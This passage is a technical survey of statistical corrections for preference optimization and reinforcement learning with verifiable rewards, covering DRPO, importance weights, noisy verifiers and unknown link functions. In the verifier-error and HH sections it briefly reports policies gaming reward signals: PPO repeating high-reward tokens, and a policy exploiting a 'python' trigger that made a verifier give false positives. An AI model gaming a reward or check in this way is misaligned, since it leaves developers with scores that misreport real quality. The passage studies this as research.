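Most preference data contain comparisons instead of ratings. Xu and colleagues adapt the doubly robust score to them in a method called doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). Each record has a prompt $x$, two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ that the reference policy gave independently, and a label $z$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $a_1$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g^*(x,a,a')$ be the true probability that people prefer $a$ to $a'$. DRPO aims to maximize the probability that the new policy's answer beats one from the reference policy:

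$$p^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g^*(x,a,a')\big].$$

A policy identical to the reference scores 0.5. The definition uses neither a reward nor a link function, so it allows intransitive preferences. (*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps a reward but leaves the link function unknown.) With intransitive preferences, the best policy depends on the opponent. For example, if preferences are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the reference policy mostly plays rock, the best policy plays paper.

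If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy class includes the policy that always gives the best answer, that policy maximizes both the win probability and the expected reward. If the class excludes that policy, different policies can maximize the two quantities, because the win probability levels off as one answer's reward advantage over the other grows.

The direct estimator of $p^*(\pi)$ uses a fitted preference model $\hat g$. It samples answers from $\pi$ and averages their predicted chances against the two recorded answers. The importance-sampling estimator uses the labels instead. With $w(a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$, it averages

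$$\tfrac12\big[w(a_1)\,z + w(a_2)\,(1-z)\big].$$

The doubly robust score combines them:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,a,a_1)+\hat g(x,a,a_2)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\big[w(a_1)-w(a_2)\big]\,\big[z-\hat g(x,a_1,a_2)\big].$$

The minus sign appears because the score uses every pair twice, once in each order. Reversing the order changes the label from $z$ to $1-z$ and the prediction from $\hat g$ to $1-\hat g$, so the residual keeps its size but changes sign. Using both orders lowers the variance.

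For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the reference policy gives equally often, and people prefer A to B 70% of the time. A policy that always answers A is compared with another A half the time and with B half the time, so its true win probability is $\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.7) = 0.6$. If the preference model predicts that A beats B 90% of the time, the direct estimate is 0.7. Half of the recorded pairs contain one A and one B. In these pairs, A has a weight of 2 and B has a weight of 0, and A wins 20 percentage points less often than predicted, so the correction averages $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$. In the other half, both answers are the same and their weights cancel. The overall correction is therefore $-0.1$, which brings the estimate to 0.6.

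If the analyst wrongly believes that the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, A's weight falls to 1.25 and the estimate becomes 0.64. As with numerical rewards, the bias is a product of the two errors. A pair of answers affects the estimate's correction only if the new policy changes their relative probability.

DRPO then chooses the policy that maximizes the doubly robust estimate minus the usual penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_{\text{ref}})$. During training, the first part of the score makes answers that the preference model predicts will be preferred more likely. The second part makes the annotator's choice more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and this effect is stronger when the preference model gave that choice a low probability.

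### Three regret bounds

Xu and colleagues compare DRPO with PPO and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Each method's regret is at most the sum of the entries in its row below, apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms. Here $n$ is the number of records, $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $E_r$ is the root mean squared error of the fitted reward. $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the root mean squared error of the ratio $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which would be 1 if the reference policy were known exactly. In the PPO and DRPO rows, $1/\epsilon$ is the largest allowed ratio between a candidate policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's. In the DPO row, $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any answer.

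| Method | KL penalty | Sampling | Fitted functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{v/n}$ | $E_r/\sqrt\epsilon$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}/\epsilon$ | $\sqrt{v/n}\,/(\beta\epsilon)$ | $E_{\text{ref}}/\epsilon$ |
| DRPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{v/n}\,/\epsilon$ | $E_r E_{\text{ref}}/\epsilon$ |

The main text of the paper treats $\epsilon$ as a constant and omits it. DRPO then has a clear advantage in the last column, because the reward error enters PPO's bound and the reference error enters DPO's, both at first order, while only the product of the two errors enters DRPO's. If the Bradley-Terry model fails, DRPO has a similar bound on the loss in win probability, with the error of $\hat g$ in place of $E_r$.

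The comparison is less clear when $\epsilon$ is included again. If the largest ratio is 100, DRPO's last entry is smaller than PPO's only when $E_{\text{ref}}$ is below about 0.1. DRPO has the larger sampling term even when the reference policy is known exactly. For $E_r = 0.1$, that term falls below PPO's reward term only with more than about $10{,}000\,v$ records.

If the developer knows the reference policy exactly, the last column is zero for both DPO and DRPO. DRPO's main theoretical advantage over DPO is then that it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

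These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove lower regret. Xu and colleagues argue that regret does depend on the errors in some settings. For instance, PPO's regret is proportional to the reward error when the reward is linear and the prompts follow a normal distribution. They also argue that a fixed error in the reference policy leaves DPO with regret that more data cannot remove.

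The DPO entry looks pessimistic for a flexible policy, though. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, DPO learns $\pi \propto \hat\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$. If $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ makes a bad answer ten times too likely, the learned policy does too. But with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 22,000, so the tenfold error hardly matters. The DPO bound also requires stronger assumptions than the other two. The best answer to every prompt must lead all others by at least a fixed amount $c$. Every answer must also have a probability of at least $\epsilon$, so no prompt can have more than $1/\epsilon$ possible answers.

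### Long answers and bounded weights

A bound on the probability ratios is plausible for a choice among a few drugs but much less so for long answers, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose training changes the log probability of each token by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a 200-token answer, the log of the weight then has a variance of 8. The weights must average 1, so if their logs are roughly normal, the median weight is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, and the coverage coefficient is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. For a 2,000-token answer, the median is $e^{-40}$ and the coefficient is $e^{80}$, which is more than $10^{34}$.

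Measured ratios can be even more extreme. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's probabilities for answers to competition mathematics problems with and without feedback on a first attempt. The average log ratio was 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, a factor of more than $10^{61}$. A policy trained with a KL penalty should stay closer to its reference than that, but small differences per token would still add up over a long answer.

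With such weights, the doubly robust correction nearly vanishes in a typical dataset, as it does for rare actions. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove a version of this result and test several estimators on human preference data. They estimate a model's win rate against a pool of opponents, using human labels collected for other models and predictions from small language models acting as judges.

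In one test, the average error was 0.26 for the plug-in estimate, 0.13 for the doubly robust estimate, and 0.11 for a correction that gave every human label the same weight. The doubly robust estimate's weighted correction beat the unweighted one in only three of eight combinations of target model and judging method. The test may understate what exact weights can do, because the models' probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the ratios used as weights. Xiang and colleagues' proposed method had the lowest error in all eight combinations. It gives more weight to labelled answers that are close in meaning to the target model's answers, and it assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar answers.

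Two papers on reinforcement learning from a model's own recent answers try to control the weights token by token. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) sets the weight to 1 for tokens that pass an acceptance test. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) weights each token using only the ratios up to that point.

Large weights do more harm when maximizing the estimate than when evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose an annotator preferred a 200-token answer, and the reference policy gave each of its tokens a probability of one half. A policy that always gives this answer gets a weight of $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. The KL penalty is only about 5.5 with $\beta = 0.04$, the value Xu and colleagues use. With nothing else to limit the weights, the highest-scoring policy would repeat the preferred answers in the records. The assumption of bounded ratios excludes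 such policies from the class, but a language model is flexible enough to represent them.

Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training. DRPO is therefore close to the plug-in method where the policy has moved far from the reference, and it applies the full correction only where probabilities have changed little. Their regret bound assumes unclipped weights and an exact maximizer, so it doesn't directly apply to the models they trained.

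### Testing the estimator and the trained models

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on a task where they could calculate the right answer. They fine-tuned a small language model to continue film reviews from IMDb and used it as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier supplied a reward for each continuation, and they drew preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model with those rewards. They then trained a second policy with DPO. Its true probability of beating the reference policy was 0.681.

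The estimator was tested on this probability with a right or wrong preference model and a right or wrong reference policy, in all four combinations. The right preference model was the one that had produced the labels, and the wrong one returned random numbers between 0 and 1. The wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimator had a much larger error when both the preference model and the reference policy were wrong than in the other three cases.

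They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated win probability.

| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

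When only the preference model is right, the error keeps falling as the records accumulate, as it should. When only the reference policy is right, the error levels off at about 0.13, although in theory it should go to zero. Clipping is a likely cause, since this test capped the weights at 100. A random preference model predicts 0.5 on average, so if the true value was again near 0.68, its direct estimate would be off by about 0.18. The correction would then have removed less than a third of the error. This case matters most to a developer who knows the reference policy but not people's preferences.

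The next experiments trained policies. In one, models of about 1 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The reference policy was misspecified because its developers had trained it on a filtered subset of the data. When GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of summaries, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO, DPO and seven variants of DPO. Its win rate was 57.5% against ORPO, between 63.5% and 72.5% against four other variants, 90% against CPO and 98.5% against IPO.

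Double robustness probably doesn't explain all of this. IPO (identity preference optimization) has the same target as DRPO, so a 98.5% win rate probably reflects differences in training as well as in statistical method. Xu and colleagues ran the DPO variants mostly with default settings but searched over settings for PPO. The closest result, 57.5%, is also uncertain. All seven win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 judged pairs per comparison. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the 57.5% would be 3.5 points.

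The judge's own preferences also affect the results. For summaries, it was instructed to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea, whereas human annotators often favour longer answers. A method that learned the annotators' preferences more accurately could therefore lose. The judge can also overlook mistakes. In one post, students spent two weeks looking for a boy with an impressive name. The winning summary says that they terrified him for four weeks, and the losing one says that they searched for four years. The judge praised the winner for clarity and brevity.

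The other task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and models with 1.5 billion parameters. PPO learned to repeat high-reward tokens when the reward model was overconfident, so Xu and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model with an accuracy of 72.1%. DRPO with the same preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and performed about as well as DPO. A version of DRPO with a more general preference model, which allows intransitive preferences, did best.

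The objective, as well as the correction, may contribute to the 57%. PPO maximizes a reward with no upper limit, so overestimating an answer's reward by 10 points can raise its score by 10. In DRPO's direct estimate, the same error can raise a win probability to at most 1. Training on the direct estimate without the residuals would separate the two explanations.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of more general instructions, DRPO did about as well as three DPO variants designed for noisy labels (cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO) and better than the other variants. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of the policy before preference training. Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would improve with a preference model that also allows for label noise. They did not test DRPO on much larger models.

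### Corrections without growing weights

DRPO's weights grow as the policy moves away from the reference, because it corrects the value of the new policy. One can instead correct the loss used to fit the reward model, which depends only on the reference policy's answers. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, do this with a second, more flexible preference model. Write $\ell_\theta$ for the usual loss with reward parameters $\theta$, and $\bar\ell_\theta$ for its average over the labels that the second model predicts for a pair. They minimize

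$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell_\theta(\text{pair}_i, z_i) - \bar\ell_\theta(\text{pair}_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new pairs}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell_\theta(\text{pair})\big].$$

If the reference policy is right, the two terms with $\bar\ell_\theta$ cancel on average, so they don't change the parameters the method would find with unlimited data. They reduce noise because a developer can sample any number of new pairs, which removes much of the chance variation in which pairs annotators saw. The same approach works for DPO, where the policy's parameters define the reward.

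The same cancellation limits the method. If the reward model is misspecified, the method converges to the same wrong reward as ordinary training, with less noise, so the regret from misspecification remains. If the model is correctly specified, the gain disappears in large samples, because the average gradient is then zero for every pair and it no longer matters which pairs are in the data. Ye and colleagues report that judges preferred their method's answers to the baselines' in 77% to 81% of comparisons on the HH data.

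Developers now often replace human annotators with language models, whose labels are cheap but biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct for this bias with a smaller set of human labels. Their first method, debiased DPO, starts from the DPO loss on many pairs with AI labels. On the human-labelled pairs, it computes the loss twice, once with each kind of label, and subtracts the weighted average difference between the two. The weights adjust for the two sets of answers coming from different models. They can be large, but they stay fixed during training because neither of those models changes.

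Like DRPO, their second method estimates the probability of beating the reference policy, with the AI judge as the preference model. Its weights depend on the policy being trained, so they grow during training. Xia and colleagues don't assume that the weights are bounded, only that a moment slightly higher than the second is finite. The roughly log-normal weights in the 2,000-token example meet this condition even though their coverage coefficient is above $10^{34}$, so meeting it doesn't make the estimate usable. In practice, their algorithm also clips the weights. Their regret bound also includes a term for how far training stops short of the best policy, a shortfall taken to be zero in the bound for DRPO.

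To test both methods, Xia and colleagues biased their AI judges towards the first answer, the longer summary or the judge's own style. The judges agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the data had target labels. Both methods did better than training on a mix of the two kinds of labels and came close to the results of training on target labels alone. For summaries and dialogue, however, the target labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for human annotators.

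All of these methods take some set of labels as the truth, so any distortion in those labels remains.

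## When the feedback misreports the reward

To correct distorted labels, an analyst needs a model of how true rewards turn into recorded ones. The simplest model covers rewards that are either 0 or 1. For example, software that grades math answers may record a 1 for some wrong answers and a 0 for some right ones.

### Known error rates

Suppose an action succeeds with probability $p$. The *false-positive rate* $\rho^+$ is the probability that the records show a success when the action failed. The *false-negative rate* $\rho^-$ is the probability that they show a failure when it succeeded. The recorded reward $\tilde r$ then averages

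$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-\rho^-)\,p + \rho^+(1-p) = \rho^+ + J\,p, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Solving for $p$ gives an unbiased correction, which replaces each recorded reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

If every action has the same error rates and $J$ is positive, the errors shrink the differences between actions by the factor $J$ but keep their ranking. With enough records, the plug-in method would therefore choose the best action even if it used the uncorrected labels. Correcting the estimates doesn't change the choice, because it subtracts the same constant from each one and then divides them all by $J$. The correction matters when the decision maker weighs the reward against something on another scale, such as the cost of a training programme or a KL penalty.

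The errors also make the estimates noisier. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, $J$ is 0.3, and the correction turns a recorded success into 2.33 and a recorded failure into −1. For an action that succeeds half the time, the analyst needs 11 times as many records to match the precision of error-free labels.

Error rates that differ between actions can reverse their ranking. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and both of its error rates are 0.05. Another succeeds 50% of the time, but 40% of its failures are recorded as successes and none of its successes are recorded as failures. The average recorded rewards are $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.59$ and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, so the worse action looks better no matter how many records there are.

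Correcting each action with its own error rates recovers the true values, 0.6 and 0.5. Correcting both with the average false-positive and false-negative rates (0.225 and 0.025) gives 0.49 and 0.63, which still ranks the second action first. The rates also have to be fairly accurate, because this correction, unlike the doubly robust score, is not orthogonal. If the analyst believes that the second action's false-positive rate is 0.2 instead of 0.4, its corrected value is 0.625, and it again ranks above the first.

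### Noisy verifiers in language-model training

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program called a verifier replaces the fitted reward model. It compares an answer with a reference answer, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Different verifiers make different kinds of mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers. In one study on competition mathematics, a rule-based verifier had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model acting as verifier had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. $J$ was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the language model.

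*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models training as competition between ways of reasoning. In the model, accuracy rises at a rate proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero, and collapses when $J$ is negative. If error rates are the same for all answers, errors should seemingly only slow training down, and more computation should close the resulting gap in accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction by training two small language models on school mathematics with artificial verifier errors. The gap persisted even with much more computation.

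A KL penalty is one reason the gap can persist. Suppose the reference policy gives right and wrong answers equally often and $\beta = 0.5$. The exact solution of the penalized problem then gives the right answer 88% of the time with correct rewards, but 73% if $J = 0.5$, and longer training does not change these figures. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the result that noise only affects speed assumes that there is no such penalty.

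El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the correction to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each question and turns their rewards into

$$A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)}{\text{standard deviation}(\tilde r)}.$$

This standardization cancels the correction, since subtracting a constant from all rewards and dividing them by another leaves $A_i$ unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without label errors. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction works directly there.

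The next table shows Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct rewards at known rates.

| False-positive and false-negative rates | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
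| 0.2, 0.3 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Removing bias can't explain all of the gain. With mild noise, the corrected Llama model did better than the one trained on error-free rewards, although the correction at best reproduces the error-free training signal on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it may also act as regularization. In Dr. GRPO, a correction with one pair of error rates for all answers divides the reward term by $J$. A developer could get the same updates from uncorrected rewards by multiplying the KL weight by $J$ and dividing the learning rate by $J$. Part of the gain may therefore come from better training settings, which a developer could find without knowing the error rates. Gupta and Joshi also note that the experiments left out ratio clipping, a standard limit on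 the size of updates, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy without the correction by about 6 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues then used existing reward models as verifiers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. The correction raised accuracy on mathematics by 2.3 to 6.7 points across four combinations of language model and reward model. For programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than deliberately altered numbers, so the false-positive rates during training could be higher than these estimates.

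One of their comparisons shows how much results vary. In it, they ran GRPO with the corrected rewards but kept the usual standardization, which should have had no effect. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The full correction improved on uncorrected GRPO by 2.7 and 2.8 points, less than the 3.7-point drop, so chance may explain part of these gains.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same correction, which they call backward, and a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. To see how one rate can be enough, give accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected answers a weight of $-(1-\rho^-)$. A right answer then has an average weight of

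$$(1-\rho^-)\,\rho^- - \rho^-(1-\rho^-) = 0,$$

and a wrong answer has an average weight of $\rho^+\rho^- - (1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-) = -J$. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, in the same direction as with correct rewards. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the step. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, accepted answers have zero weight and training learns only from rejections.

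Learning mainly from rejections suits many real verifiers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that when a language model checked its own answers, its rejections were almost always right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers. Public test suites for code caught 82% to 91%.

When every answer has the same false-negative rate, these weights equal the recorded reward minus a constant, which doesn't change the average update. The correction does more when the rate varies with the form of the answer. Cai and colleagues estimate the rate during training by having a small language model recheck some answers that the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

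### Errors that depend on the answer

Some earlier work had suggested that RLVR hardly needs accurate labels. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Their model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when they flipped none. Other researchers trained on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5% of the result with correct answers.

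Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the verifier did not recognize the same answer in a different format. After removing the right answers, Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,769 problems whose reference answers really were wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

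None of the five modified algorithms tested made up for the damage when half of the reference answers were wrong. One of them was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true error rates.

The difference comes from the noise models. The corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. But when the reference answer is wrong, the verifier always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer.

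Suppose that half of the reference answers are wrong, and that on each question the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time, one common wrong answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If every wrong reference is that common wrong answer, the false-negative rate on those questions is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0.5. Over all questions, the average rates are 0.5 and 0.25, so $J$ is 0.25. If the verifier made random errors at these average rates, right answers would have a higher average recorded reward (0.5) than wrong ones (0.25). But where the reference is wrong, the right answer always gets 0 and the common wrong answer always gets 1. Correcting with the average rates turns these rewards into −1 and 3, which favours the wrong answer even more strongly.

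In Zhu and Kang's data, the model had generated the wrong reference answers before training, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was more than twice as high as with correct references. High reward was therefore a sign that the model was repeating its old mistakes.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than those trained on the originals. The forward correction did not reliably help here either.

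Errors can do even more harm if a policy can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* added systematic errors to verifiers for arithmetic problems. False negatives had about the same effect as random noise. But in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the word "python" triggered false positives, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without errors. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

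Such an error can do little harm at first, because an answer that the policy rarely gives barely affects the average false-positive rate. Training then makes that answer common. The same mechanism led the search to the rare, overrated answer in the three-answer example, except that the overestimate now comes from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the noise-aware corrections have not been tested against this kind of error. They conclude that whether a policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

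### Flipped preferences and the link function

Suppose each annotator's label has the same probability $q$ of being the wrong way round. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the true preferences, the recorded ones follow

$$P(\text{label favours } a_1) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma\big(r^*(x,a_1)-r^*(x,a_2)\big).$$

For $q$ below ½, this probability still increases with the reward gap, so random flips turn the logistic link into another increasing link. The new link levels off at $q$ and $1-q$ instead of 0 and 1. If $q = 0.1$, even an answer with a far lower reward than its rival wins about 10% of the time.

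A reward model that assumes the logistic link then underestimates large gaps most. It estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.78, a gap of 3 as 1.83 and a gap of 8 as 2.19. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B, C and D are worth 8, 6, 3 and 0, and annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The fitted model puts A 2.19 above D, B 1.83 above C, and C 1.83 above D. B is therefore 3.66 above D and ranks above A, even though the model matches all three observed win rates exactly.

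If $q$ is known, the analyst can correct the loss in the same way as a binary reward. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states it, the corrected loss for a recorded winner $a_w$ and loser $a_l$ is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(a_w,a_l) - q\,\ell(a_l,a_w)}{1-2q},$$

where $\ell(a_w,a_l)$ is the usual loss and $\ell(a_l,a_w)$ is the loss for the reversed label. On average over the flips, this equals the loss with correct labels.

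*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset and compared each trained policy with one that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels. Ordinary DPO won 40.7% of comparisons on average. The corrected loss, given the true flip rate, won 45.3%, which closed about half of the gap to 50%. One likely obstacle is the minus sign in the formula, which lets a flexible model lower the corrected loss without limit by fitting every recorded label more and more strongly, including the wrong ones. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable, won 53% to 55%.

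### Learning the policy without knowing the link

In practice, nobody knows $q$, and flips are only one reason why the link might not be logistic. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus therefore assumes only that

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \Phi\big(r^*(x,a_1)-r^*(x,a_2)\big)$$

for some unknown increasing function $\Phi$. The target is the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest reward among those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. This policy has the familiar form $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$ for some $\beta$. Solving for the reward and subtracting removes the term that depends only on the prompt:

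$$r^*(x,a_1)-r^*(x,a_2) = \beta\,t^*, \qquad t^* = \log\frac{\pi^*(a_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(a_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid x)}.$$

The probability of a preference is therefore $\Phi(\beta t^*)$. The prompt and the two answers affect this probability only through the number $t^*$, called an *index*. Econometricians call this a *single-index model* and have long used such models to study consumer choices. Each candidate policy $\pi_\theta$ has an index $t_\theta$ of the same form. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, then $t^*$ is among these indices, and the analyst can look for it without a separate reward model.

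Because $\Phi$ is unknown, the analyst cannot separate $\beta$ from the steepness of the link, and so can learn the index only up to its scale. The analyst sets the scale after training by strengthening or weakening the policy's departure from the reference until it reaches the KL limit. This step needs prompts but no labels.

Even when the link is unknown, comparisons can determine more than the order of the gaps, because gaps have to add up. If A leads B by one amount and B leads C by another, A must lead C by their sum. With at least three possible answers and enough variety in the gaps, the only transformation that preserves these sums is multiplying every gap by a constant. However, the annotators need to compare enough different pairs. The three comparisons in the four-answer example fit any link. Comparing B with D directly would reveal a problem, because B would win about 90% of the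 time, while the fitted logistic model predicts 97.5%.

Kallus proposes three ways to find the policy.

For each candidate policy, the *profiled* learner sorts the recorded pairs by their index $t_\theta$, fits the non-decreasing link that best matches the labels, and calculates the likelihood. It then chooses the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that this finds the right policy with unlimited data but gives no convergence rate. The fitted link has jumps, which make the search over policies difficult.

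The *orthogonalized* learner replaces the curve with a smooth regression of the labels on the index. The regression is a nuisance function, and its errors have only a second-order effect on the policy. If the link is smooth enough, these errors do not worsen the convergence rate. Reversing the sign of the index leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the analyst has to check afterwards that a higher index goes with winning.

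The *ranking* learner compares pairs with other pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate the link. If annotators chose the first answer in one pair and the second answer in another, the index should usually be higher for the pair where they chose the first answer. The learner maximizes how often this holds. Its guarantee can be much weaker than the orthogonalized learner's. For one fairly complex type of policy class, its error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as many records instead of 16.

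Counting correct rankings gives no useful gradient for training a neural network, so the practical version uses a smooth loss. Let $s_i$ be the index of pair $i$ with the preferred answer first. DPO minimizes the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ over pairs, and the ranking learner minimizes the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s_i-s_j})$ over pairs of pairs. The smooth loss uses a logistic curve again, so the theorem for exact ranking doesn't cover the practical version.

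Kallus tested the learners on simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 recorded comparisons in each of 1,000 runs. The link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted by $s$ in opposite directions, as if half of the annotators favoured whichever answer came first and half favoured the second. With $s = 0$, the link was logistic and all methods did well. As $s$ grew, the rewards of DPO and the ranking learner fell, though the ranking learner was somewhat robust to small shifts. The orthogonalized learner did best at every value of $s$. The profiled learner's reward was lower but almost unaffected by the shift.

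A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model scored two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Kallus drew labels from those scores with the same family of links. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve, and the new learners were more robust. But the order among the new learners changed, and the ranking learner was the most stable, while the profiled and orthogonalized learners were noisy. The experiment had only four repetitions, so it is weak evidence about which learner to use. It also doesn't show whether the methods suit human preferences, because a reward model supplied the true rewards.

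The method handles random flips without knowing their rate, but the same link has to apply to every pair. If annotators make more mistakes on long answers, the label depends on length as well as on the reward gap, and the single-index model fails. If they consistently favour long answers, the model may fit well, but the reward it recovers includes the bias, which DRPO would learn too.

### Response times

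Choices contain little information about the size of a large reward gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, the better answer wins 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.97% when it is 8. In 100 comparisons, it would lose about twice with the smaller gap and probably never with the larger one. The information one comparison gives about the gap is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of winning, and it is about 50 times smaller for the larger gap.

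Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the time each choice took as well as the choice itself. They use a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for either answer. Evidence accumulates faster when the reward gap is larger, so the person decides sooner. With thresholds that reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the average decision time falls by almost half when the gap rises from 4 to 8. If the choices are coded as +1 or −1, the gap is proportional to the average choice divided by the average time.

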